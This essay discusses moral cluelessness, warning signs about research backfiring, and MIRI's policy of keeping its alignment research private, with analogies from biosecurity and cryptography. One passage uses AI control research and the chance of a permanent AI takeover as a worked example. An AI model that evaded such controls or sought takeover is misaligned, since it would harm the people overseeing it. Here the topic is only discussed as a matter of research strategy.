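A non-consequentialist could appeal to the philosopher James Lenman's view, published in 2000, that people should ordinarily not treat effects as a moral concern if even a very conscientious person couldn't foresee them. MacAskill and Mogensen answered that there is no sensible cut-off for what counts as foreseeable. Suppose pressing a button brings a small benefit, with a chance of killing one person that is just low enough to ignore. If the person about to press it learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, they should obviously think again. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, but the button only risks killing people, while the remote effects of shopping are as likely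 to save people as to kill them. The magic dice are a better answer to Lenman, because rolling them could also either save or kill, and it still seems wrong to roll them.

Another reply is that nobody has grounds for complaint, because the drive is no more likely to harm any given person than to help them, so each person could accept it in advance. Against this, MacAskill and Mogensen pointed to an ambulance, imagined by the philosopher Frances Kamm, with a computer that makes it run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in the town may be safer on average with this ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. But towns run ordinary ambulances knowing that one will occasionally hit somebody, and few people object. Kamm's ambulance may be objectionable because its makers designed it to run people over, and a drive to the shops is more like running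 an ordinary ambulance.

It is also unclear whether keeping still counts as merely allowing things to happen. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the person on top moves. Lying there seems much closer to killing than to letting die. MacAskill and Mogensen admitted that they were "not totally confident" that their argument supports immobility, but they expected whatever it did require to be nearly as unattractive. A safety team that keeps quiet while its employer advertises the team's approval is arguably in a similar position to the person lying still.

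"The Paralysis Argument" proposes avoiding paralysis by acting to improve the very long-run future. The foreseeable benefit of buying groceries is tiny compared with the unforeseeable effects, but the expected benefit of reducing the risk of human extinction may be just as large as those effects. The paper's examples are work on engineered pandemics and on climate change. This solution permits only actions with that aim: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". The paper accepts this result and observes that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone, is just as demanding.

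AI safety work would presumably be one of the few things this way out permits. But the way out helps only if people can tell which projects make the long-run future better.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that there is no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who want to do as much good as possible and give equal weight to everyone, however distant. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets it out in three steps. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would rate it higher. Second, if they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason in either direction. Third, everyone's understanding of the total consequences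 of any action is that coarse.

The last step matters most for warning signs. Many possible consequences have not occurred to anyone, a problem DiGiovanni calls "unawareness". The consequences people have thought of are a tiny and probably biased sample. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he suggested that a bias towards action may make people think of reasons why a project would work, while an aversion to risk may make them think of reasons why it wouldn't. What they read and whom they talk to also affect which ideas reach them. Nobody knows which way these biases lean overall, so people can't correct for them.

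Under DiGiovanni's rule, people may prefer an action only if it does better on *every* reasonable estimate. He applied the rule to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad aims. This research might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also speed up AI or make companies complacent. DiGiovanni guessed that its effect on the probability of a permanent takeover, followed by expansion into space, lies between a fall of two percentage points and a rise of one. He admitted that he had made the numbers up, and his point was that any such numbers would be arbitrary. Someone who took the midpoint would expect a fall of half a point and go ahead. DiGiovanni won't take the midpoint, because he sees no reason to weight the estimates in that way or any other. He also doubts that anyone can say how much better a future under human control would be, once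 they count everything that might happen in space.

That is a severe rule. If 99 reasonable estimates favoured a project and one didn't, the rule would give no basis for preferring either option. It resembles a checklist on which a single "yes" flags an action, except that it also blocks the case for inaction. DiGiovanni thinks people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, which don't depend on the total consequences. He does not conclude that they should do nothing, or that nothing matters.

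MacAskill has a different answer to unforeseeable effects. In a remark DiGiovanni quotes, he said the chance of unexpected harm "cancels out" against the chance of unexpected good, so people can go back to relying on the effects they can estimate. This is consistent with the Paralysis Argument, since the effects do cancel for anyone who thinks doing harm is no worse than allowing it. DiGiovanni objects that each newly discovered danger should change people's beliefs about the dangers they haven't discovered yet, so the chances of unexpected harm and good won't stay balanced. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that this was "great news", because if a discovery shows which way the estimates are biased, people can correct them and act. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that their net effect is unclear.

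In practice, the dispute is about whether effects that people can't assess should count as zero. If they should, a modest foreseeable benefit is enough to decide between two projects, but otherwise it doesn't settle the choice.

### Schmied's reply

Schmied and DiGiovanni argued about this in June 2026, in the comments under Schmied's list. Their subject, remote from everyday AI safety, was whether our world might be a simulation and, if so, how our actions would affect whoever is running it. Schmied said he could easily think of motives that would make a good outcome here good or neutral for the simulators, but hardly any that would make it bad for them. DiGiovanni replied that these ideas were a biased and "super tiny sliver" of what a fully informed person would consider. Schmied responded that "we know more than that" and can make reasonable guesses about the simulators' intentions. He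 called this answer simplistic and said a proper one would take some time.

This answer is weak when applied to simulators, since nobody has ever observed one. It is much stronger for most AI safety work, because people have seen how companies, investors and governments reacted to earlier research and have some idea why. In a comment on *Cluelessness*, for example, Schmied doubted that the possible harms of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the obvious benefits.

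DiGiovanni also allows people to trust their judgement in settings where they understand well how their actions lead to results and have a record of success in similar cases. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay responding to his argument, challenges him on where such settings end. DiGiovanni's own test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. The test is hard to apply, but it does separate claims that people have some means of judging, such as "This tool will help attackers more than defenders over the next two years", from claims that they don't, such as "This tool will make the universe worse". A claim of sign reversal should name an outcome and a period, and one that does is much less exposed to unawareness than a claim about everything that will ever happen.

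In another discussion of long-term consequences, charbel raphael, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended work on extinction risk by arguing, roughly, that people who do it need to identify a specific problem and plausibly reduce it, but don't have to estimate every effect until the end of time. This addresses doubts about the value of the distant future, but not the possibility that a project will raise the risk it is meant to lower, which is what most warning signs are about.

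### What people do in practice

When a rule objects to everything, people may stop acting, ignore the rule, or apply it only to projects they already dislike. The evidence for each is anecdotal.

Some people do stop or change direction. One participant in the Forum discussions cited uncertainty about backfire as one reason for not working on AI safety. Another kept concluding that AI projects were nearly as likely to do harm as good, and ended up working almost entirely on building knowledge and training people. That may be sensible, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because training new researchers showed three warning signs in the table above. Schmied has argued for doing less for a different reason, which is that working hard towards a goal distorts people's judgement about it, but "certainly" does not endorse doing nothing.

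Institutions are more likely to stop when "no" is the default. Sunstein's example is the "drug lag": nobody may sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so every extra demand for testing delays treatment without anyone having to decide that patients should wait. The same would happen in a research group if its results stayed private until someone approved their release. Where the default is "yes", a warning may lead to an uncomfortable discussion without stopping the work.

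People often seem to ignore the rule. Sunstein found versions of the precautionary principle in at least fourteen international documents. But governments still approve new products and technologies that carry some possible risk, so they can't be following the strong version to the letter. DiGiovanni's argument met a similar response at first. Tremlett and Aldred (2026) launched an essay competition for critiques of it in *Announcing*, where they wrote that the implications for effective altruists would be severe if he was right, but that there had been "little public response". Ben West commented that objections of this kind were among the strongest to his own work and that he would welcome more discussion of them. Another commenter sometimes found the subject demoralising to think about. The competition drew 76 essays, and the judges did not award the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for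 an exceptional solution or critique.

Someone who finds such an argument strong but keeps working may be ignoring it, or may have weighed it and decided that the stakes justify the risk. An outside observer can't tell which. Karnofsky weighed it and went ahead, although he thought his chance of doing good was barely better than even. Ignoring a sign that flags everything does no harm in itself, because its flags carry no information, but people who get used to dismissing warnings about backfire may then dismiss a better one.

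Selective use is the hardest of the three to detect, because the person raising the objection may be sincere. A rule that can condemn anything can be invoked against whatever someone wants to condemn. Sunstein wrote that European farmers invoked precaution to hold back American competitors, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. He gave no figures, but the motive is easy to understand.

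Selective use also changes what a flag means. Suppose that 100 projects all show a certain warning sign, and 20 of them will reverse. A critic mentions the sign only when she already dislikes a project, and she dislikes 8 of the 20 that will reverse and 12 of the 80 that won't. Her objections have a precision of 40%, twice the base rate, so they are worth hearing. But all of the information comes from her dislike, because every project shows the sign. If she disliked projects at random, she would still cite the same sign, but her objections would not help predict which projects will reverse.

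Her colleagues would do better to ask what she dislikes about the project, so they can argue about the real reason. They could also ask her to apply the warning sign to a project she supports and to the option of doing nothing.

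## What did MIRI gain and lose by keeping its research private?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, responded to a broad warning sign by continuing its research but no longer publishing most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders had started MIRI in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on making such systems safe. This history gave MIRI good reason to worry about speeding AI up by accident.

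Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the policy in *2018 Update* (November 2018). Most research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the step useful, if only because it would generate "data for the community" about the consequences.

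### What MIRI kept private, and why

The main private project began in 2017. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers to reduce the system's errors. The method works well, but it produces systems whose reasoning people can't easily read. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had ideas for a different foundation for AI that people could understand and aim at chosen goals from the start. MIRI's staff wrote software to test such ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They weren't trying to beat existing methods on speed, and Soares did not expect the new ones to "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

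Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a topic without talking nonsense. His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? He was confused about this at ten, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he wasn't, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. He thought people were still as confused about ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI system as mathematicians in 1700 were about infinity.

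Soares gave five reasons for keeping this work private:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its future.
- Half-formed ideas would help few outsiders. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which were much less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.
- Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they didn't have to write everything up or defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
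- Insights that make alignment less confusing might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers could think more freely when they didn't have to worry about that.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to deal with it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others would apply to any small research group working on a hard problem against a deadline. Soares mentioned that many startup founders find that secrecy helps them concentrate, and a commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions* thought the policy "quite sensible" for focus alone. The policy could therefore have been worthwhile even if every fear about publishing was a false alarm.

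### Did privacy help researchers think?

Soares's most unusual argument was that researchers who expect to publish everything in effect search only for ideas that are safe to publish. Many researchers, himself included, flinched from new ideas if they hadn't thought through the possible effects on AI capabilities, and they usually hadn't, because doing so takes a lot of effort. Soares feared that most of the deep insights MIRI wanted were among the ideas they avoided. When MIRI set aside rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would get out, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

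These reports are the main evidence that the policy had a benefit, but they are weak evidence because the researchers were judging their own thinking and knew what the privacy was meant to achieve. The retreats may also have worked for reasons other than privacy. In its end-of-year review, MIRI (2020) noted that small research retreats seemed to lead to unusually productive conversations, and supposed that this was largely because they were novel and short. A better test would have compared open and closed retreats of the same length.

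The argument is also partly circular. Researchers flinched from ideas because they had learned to see them as possibly dangerous, so privacy relieved an inhibition that the warning sign had helped to create. This was a sensible way to stay careful and still get work done if the danger was real, but if it wasn't, MIRI could have got the same relief by worrying less, without keeping its research private.

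### "Until proven harmless"

Soares wrote that many insights related to alignment are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Because MIRI worked on alignment, this warning sign applies to nearly everything it did, so it can't help anyone decide which results to withhold.

He argued that nobody could tell the safe insights from the unsafe ones in advance, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why. He did not claim to have a better warning sign.

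Soares's example of an insight that would be safe to publish was interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors. An ordinary program that computes a square root returns a number that is slightly off. In interval arithmetic, the program takes a lower and an upper bound and returns bounds on the answer, so if the input lies between 2 and 3, the square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74. Working out how to do this takes careful thought about errors, and the result makes calculations more trustworthy but certainly not faster. Someone who discovered interval arithmetic today could publish it without risking speeding up AI. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

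Soares's other example was probability theory. Knowing it isn't enough to build a network that recognises cats in photographs, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers in the field still think in those terms. If MIRI's insights could play a similar role, Soares thought it much less clear that publishing them would do good.

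Both kinds can look equally harmless at first. The seventeenth-century mathematicians who worked out the odds in dice games could not have foreseen image recognition. Soares thought it very hard to know which ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later, and he argued for potentially very long delays before release. If results must stay private until proven harmless, few could therefore be released while they were still useful.

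The two examples are good evidence that prediction is hard, but not that harm is likely. Suppose one insight in 20 resembles probability theory and nobody can tell which. Withholding all 20 permanently is worthwhile only if publishing that one would do more harm than the other 19 would do good. Soares estimated neither amount, but he said he was describing his own thinking, not trying to convince every reasonable person. He also conceded that the danger mattered less if existing methods were already close to human-level general AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how anyone built it. People inside MIRI disagreed about how close such AI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

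In practice MIRI was more flexible than the wording suggests. Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019) that his research there would stay public by default. He believed strongly in working with researchers elsewhere, and MIRI agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception. A commenter on his post took the policy to mean that work should be public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone on the project thinks it obviously should be. The commenter saw the policy as "there to enable researchers" by removing the pressure to decide about publication too early, but also expected many people in machine learning to find their own work "obviously safe" when the evidence didn't justify it.

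MIRI had also published things that it had worried about. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalling that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. According to Soares, machine learning researchers weren't using it by 2018, so publishing it doesn't seem to have sped anything up. But MIRI released it after deciding it was safe, so this is little evidence about the results that MIRI decided to keep private.

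### The private project fails

Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly, even after allowing for its drawbacks. In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress on the project but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive, so any speedup from privacy wasn't enough.

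He could not tell whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Someone else should try again if MIRI made mistakes in carrying out a sound idea, but not if the theory was wrong. Outsiders might have helped him decide between these explanations, or they might have been just as puzzled, but they had no details to work from.

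Soon after the failure, some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to new experiments. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports that yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, a drop of about 30%. The 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. MIRI also funded other research from the same budget, so the private project cost at most $15.4 million for 2019 and 2020 together.

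### From private research to public campaigning

In 2018, Soares stressed that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone or build up the field. He thought that many others were already doing that and that MIRI was better at research. MIRI has since reversed these priorities almost completely.

MIRI cut back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a new strategy (MIRI 2024). Some technical work continued. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa described joining a team of three in September 2022, which later added two people. But by then MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. In 2023 they found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they had expected, and they made policy and communications their priority. In 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, which had worked on the basic theory of reasoning and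 decision-making.

By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a team working on how governments could halt the race to superintelligence. It was doing only a small amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) announced that they were giving away 1,000 electronic copies to mark the book's first anniversary. The posts on MIRI's updates page in late 2026 were mostly public outreach, including a news channel called AI StopWatch, and memos for policymakers.

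That November MIRI launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with plans to show it in cinemas and on outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the advertisement never explained what superintelligence was or why it would kill anyone. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine. MIRI's staff can read both opinions and change the advertisement, but strangers could not give this kind of feedback on the private project.

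The change of direction is poor evidence about the effects of secrecy, though. MIRI's leaders had become pessimistic about nearly all alignment research, including work that other groups were publishing. They might well have changed direction even if their own work had been public.

### What colleagues couldn't ask

Soares listed the policy's disadvantages before MIRI had experienced most of them. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would give less help to researchers elsewhere and get less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would be a social and practical burden. Soares expected these disadvantages to be substantial. He wrote that MIRI would try to make up for the difficulty with recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about depriving outsiders of ideas they hadn't found useful so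 far. He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other disadvantages.

*I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how privacy affected recruitment. Shlegeris worked on the private research and did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs. He warned readers that he couldn't answer many questions about that research, but told them to ask anyway, since this was "my problem, not yours". The lack of answers was surely also a problem for anyone deciding whether to take one of the jobs.

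Some secrecy applied inside MIRI as well. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive as people around her came to expect powerful AI sooner. Many colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She wrote that MIRI told researchers not to even ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor left before Soares announced the formal policy, so she described only the habits that came before it.

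The rule against asking is not bizarre, since government and military contractors routinely work under stricter ones, but it seems to do a small research group more harm than good. A colleague who answers "I'm on a private project" reveals almost nothing, and people trying to become less confused about a hard subject need to talk to each other. The rule also works directly against Soares's wish that researchers share ideas with colleagues first and worry about safety later.

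Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when powerful AI might arrive, arguing that discussing the question openly would bring AI sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. The warning was very probably a false alarm, because such forecasts are now commonplace and it is hard to believe that hers would have made much difference.

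Other parts of Taylor's account are disputed. She linked the atmosphere around MIRI to her severe mental health crisis in 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that a social circle hostile to MIRI was the more important cause, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Outsiders can't settle this dispute, and it has little bearing on whether the rule about not asking was a good one.

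### What donors couldn't judge

At first, MIRI still attracted large donors under its policy of secrecy. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, two years into the policy, and MIRI had enough money to skip its usual winter fundraiser. It didn't hold another until December 2025, when it set a target of $6 million.

A commenter on the Forum version of MIRI's 2025 appeal then asked for a list of outputs and budgets from recent years. The commenter thought MIRI might reasonably withhold most of its work when asking a few large donors for money, but that this was a poor way to ask the public. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested, MIRI could still report the hours spent on them, their general type and whether they were ongoing.

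Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that MIRI didn't publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. He said fear of speeding up AI was not the reason. He wrote that some donors are happy to fund this approach, while those who want a specific, known product should send MIRI less money, and that he respected their hesitation.

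The commenter objected that plenty of charities change their plans as they go and still explain to donors which projects worked and how they could tell. Pressed for examples, Sabien gave his personal opinion that a large research push in "2020/2021" had been "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. He presumably meant the private project, though Soares had already declared it a failure by the end of 2020. Sabien added that people at MIRI seem to be about right when they estimate a project's chance of success.

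Both claims may be true. A project with a 10% chance of transforming alignment research might have been worth several million dollars, even though it would probably fail. But a donor can't tell a failed project that was worth funding from one that wasn't. MIRI could help, without revealing anything technical, by publishing the chance of success it gave each past project and how the project turned out.

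MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million and secured all the available matching money, but it fell well short of its target. Secrecy may have contributed to the shortfall, but so may MIRI's shift to policy and communications. MIRI had said beforehand that it didn't know how many of its old supporters would want to fund that work.

### Would the research have gone better in the open?

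The project's failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because ambitious research usually fails anyway. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that secrecy damaged the project, and expects a project like this to fail 90% of the time if secrecy damages it and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Learning that the project failed should raise their confidence only to 53%.

Getting the useful data Clark hoped for would have required a comparison, such as a similar team doing similar research in public. The closest available comparison is the work MIRI published in 2020. Scott Garrabrant produced Cartesian frames, a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside every possibility the reasoner is considering. Hubinger reviewed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Other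 researchers could read and use all of this, while the largest project left them almost nothing. But the public projects had different people and aims, and MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its work as a whole.

It is even harder to judge whether publication would have been dangerous, because outsiders can't read the work. Circumstantial evidence suggests a false alarm. The most powerful AI systems built since 2018 came from neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI was trying to replace, and Soares had said his worry would matter less in that case. But someone else might still be able to use part of a failed project, and in 2020 many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the project.

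If the research was harmless because it was no use to anyone building AI, it may also have been little use to safety researchers, who would then have lost few good ideas when MIRI withheld it. But they clearly missed the chance to learn from the failure. Soares's policy allowed MIRI to share results with selected groups that took security seriously. A few such readers could review the abandoned work and, without releasing it, report whether it would have been dangerous to publish in 2018 and which of his three explanations fits best.

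## How does secrecy hide the evidence that an alarm was false?

Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether its private research was ever dangerous. A researcher who keeps one idea private creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she thinks of a change that might let neural networks learn from half as much data. It would make AI more capable, so she flags it as harmful to publish. She tells nobody. She doesn't test it either, because getting it to work would be capabilities research.

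If she had posted the idea, a stranger might have told her that another group had tried it years ago and that it works only on tiny models. Since she kept it secret, nobody can tell her this. She never withdraws the flag, and she remembers the idea as a dangerous one that she responsibly kept quiet. After a few years she may remember twenty such ideas. She will then conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with, although she hasn't confirmed that any of them were dangerous.

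That conclusion affects how she treats her next idea. A warning sign's precision depends on the base rate of dangerous ideas. If twenty untested ideas have convinced her that this rate is high, she will trust the same sign far more than she used to, even though she has learned nothing that justifies the added trust.

Publishing something harmful is a more visible mistake than withholding something harmless. When safety researchers publish work that may have sped up AI, other people can see it and blame them for it, though they may argue about it for years, as they have about RLHF. Nobody gets blamed for a harmless idea that was kept secret, because outsiders never see it. A group that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to make its rules stricter.

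### Fifty untested ideas

Suppose a research group has flagged 50 ideas as too dangerous to publish and has tested none of them. Anywhere from none to all 50 of the flags could be false alarms. Because the group doesn't know how many of the flagged ideas would do harm and how many are harmless, it can't calculate its precision or its false-alarm rate. Waiting until it has flagged 500 ideas wouldn't help if those were also untested.

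Now suppose the group picks ten of the 50 ideas at random and shows them to a few outside experts who promise to keep them secret. The experts search the literature, run small experiments, and find that nine of the ideas are already well known or don't work, while one is new and works. The best estimate is then that 45 of the 50 flags were false alarms, a precision of 10%. Ten is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the number of false alarms is wide, from 30 to 49. But the group now has good evidence that most of its flags were false alarms, and it had no evidence either way before.

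The false-alarm rate also depends on how many harmless ideas the group didn't flag. If the group published 100 unflagged ideas and all of them proved harmless, it flagged 45 of about 145 harmless ideas, a false-alarm rate of 31%.

The group has to choose the ten ideas at random. If its members pick which ones to show, they will probably pick those that worry them least, and their flags will look less accurate than they are. The result also doesn't make it safe to publish the other 40 ideas, since about four of them are probably new and work.

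The experts' tests can be wrong about whether a flag was justified. An idea that fails in a small experiment may work in a much larger system. Even if an idea works, publishing it might do more good than harm, so the experts haven't shown that the tenth flag was right.

### Reinvented ideas

One alignment researcher described a real case of this in August 2023. The researcher had entered the field in favour of secrecy but turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice. People often said they had extremely dangerous ideas that could substantially advance AI. When they later shared some of these ideas in confidence, the researcher recognised them from machine learning papers that had been public for several years. The evidence that the ideas worked was mixed.

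The people with the ideas hadn't searched the literature properly. In a way this was reasonable, because a thorough search is tedious and seems hardly worth doing for an idea you have already decided not to pursue. Even a search might have misled them, because failures are hard to publish. An apparent gap in the literature may be a place where several doctoral students tried something and got nowhere.

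The researcher also thought that people gain status by claiming to have a dangerous idea, because they appear clever enough to have found it and responsible enough to keep it quiet. Nobody can check the claim, so they lose nothing by exaggerating. The researcher compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset. Inside an organisation, access to secrets can become a mark of rank, and leaders can defend a decision by saying their reasons are too dangerous to share. Most of this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

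This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't include a count of how many ideas the researcher heard or how many turned out to be new. People may also have been more willing to share the ideas that worried them least, so we can't use the recollection to estimate precision. But the general pattern is believable, because so many people work on making AI more capable that a simple idea from someone outside that work has probably occurred to one of them already. The researcher would still keep an idea private in exceptional cases that met strict conditions.

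A common remedy is to let a small circle of trusted people see the dangerous ideas and build on them. The researcher expected such a circle to be overwhelmed with requests, and doubted that it would produce most of the insights the field needs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved on earlier image recognition methods. If knowledge of later advances had been shared only among that year's experts, most people who have since contributed to machine learning could never have entered the field. This is a strong objection to replacing publication with a trusted circle, but a much weaker one to asking such a circle to check ten ideas a year.

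### The case for keeping almost everything private

In May 2024 another writer on alignment called for much more secrecy. The writer argued that people who care about AI risk should discuss AI ideas only in private, with alignment researchers they trust, and should mostly keep their ideas to themselves until there was a system for doing that.

The main reason for not publishing was that making a superintelligent AI safe is much harder than making one at all, and far fewer people are working on safety, with far less money. An idea useful for both will therefore usually do more for the people who aren't being careful. The writer also thought that any design for a safe system is only a few changes away from an unsafe one. Alignment researchers need to finish first, even if they finish later than they otherwise would. Alignment also needs more work that must be done in sequence, so extra time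 helps it especially. The writer accepted that alignment would be harder if nobody published, but thought this was still better than people casually posting their research.

Some of the writer's answers to objections make a false alarm very hard to demonstrate, because they exclude the two findings that would expose most false alarms. One objection is that an idea is already public. The writer replied that this is a matter of degree, and that it is worth avoiding taking an idea from, say, 85% known to 87% known. By that standard, finding an idea in an old paper doesn't show that the flag was wrong. Another objection is that most ideas have little effect. The writer replied that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. That is true, but then testing an idea and finding it nearly useless doesn't show that the flag was wrong either.

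The post drew about 60 comments, many of them critical. One commenter said that people can't work out how to align AI without thinking about AI, and that the best people can't think well while they are afraid to talk. Another thought the writer had greatly underestimated how hard it is to find an idea that advances AI. In this commenter's view, researchers at the leading companies hear too many ideas to try them all and usually ignore those without strong experimental evidence, so the valuable knowledge is which ideas work. A third added that people who are too scared to investigate their own insights may keep overestimating them.

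If the second commenter is right, an untested idea is fairly safe, and testing it makes it valuable to a company racing ahead. The confidential test described above therefore carries a risk, because the experts would learn that a particular idea works and one of them might leak it. The risk seems worth taking for a sample of ten, but it is a good reason not to test all 50.

Another commenter used rough arithmetic. More than ten times as many people work directly on AI capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed that work up by less than 10%. Publishing safety research must speed it up by much less, unless safety researchers help capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, safety research might slow by half.

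Some invented dates illustrate this. Suppose published safety research speeds up capabilities work by 2%, and dangerous AI is ten years away. If safety researchers stop publishing, dangerous AI arrives after 10.2 years instead. If they needed nine years to make it safe, and secrecy halves their speed, they will now need 18. However, the commenter chose the figure of a half only for illustration. If secrecy slowed safety research by just 1%, the nine years would become about nine years and one month, and secrecy would help on balance. So whether secrecy helps depends mostly on how much safety researchers learn from each other's published work, which they also can't find out by keeping quiet.

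Someone objected that safety research can advance AI capabilities out of proportion to its size, and gave RLHF as an example. The first commenter doubted that example, citing Christiano's defence of the work.

Another critic guessed that alignment research had produced very few important advances in capabilities, if any, and asked for examples. If the examples were too dangerous to name, the critic suggested, a trusted third party could check them and report back without revealing them. Someone else, who agreed with the call for secrecy, mentioned having examples of work that nobody should have published, but thought that listing them would miss the point. The examples may have been excellent, but readers had no way to know, so the rule against spreading dangerous ideas also hid the best evidence for the rule. Having a third party check the examples, as the critic suggested, would have solved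 this.

The writer later described a more modest aim of getting people to weigh the effects of publishing instead of publishing by default. The writer also thought it mostly good to publish research on what goals an AI system should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals. This position is much easier to defend, and it still allows people to discover that a particular worry was mistaken.

### Secrecy in biosecurity and intelligence work

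People who try to prevent engineered pandemics face the same difficulty. Some decline to explain exactly how someone could cause one, because the explanation might help an attacker. Critics reply that these people are asking for money and new laws to counter a threat that nobody else can assess.

A dispute over bird flu shows how withholding details can make a danger look greater. In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. News reports described the virus as terrifyingly deadly, and few people could read the papers to check. Fouchier later explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. In March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing further evidence in private,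 the board recommended publication. Part of the alarm came from a mistake that readers of the papers could have corrected. That doesn't prove that publishing was safe, since the virus might still be dangerous to people.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader case against secrecy in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He accepted that secrecy can give an institution a short-term advantage, but argued that it weakens the institution over time, because outsiders can't point out its errors and insiders can use secrecy to protect themselves. A rival that works in the open corrects its mistakes and eventually does better.

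One reply is that some very secretive organizations have done excellent work for decades. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published them, but GCHQ didn't reveal this until 1997. The technique lets people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and much of the internet's security now depends on it. Also in the 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped protect a public encryption standard against a form of attack that academics didn't describe in print until around 1990.

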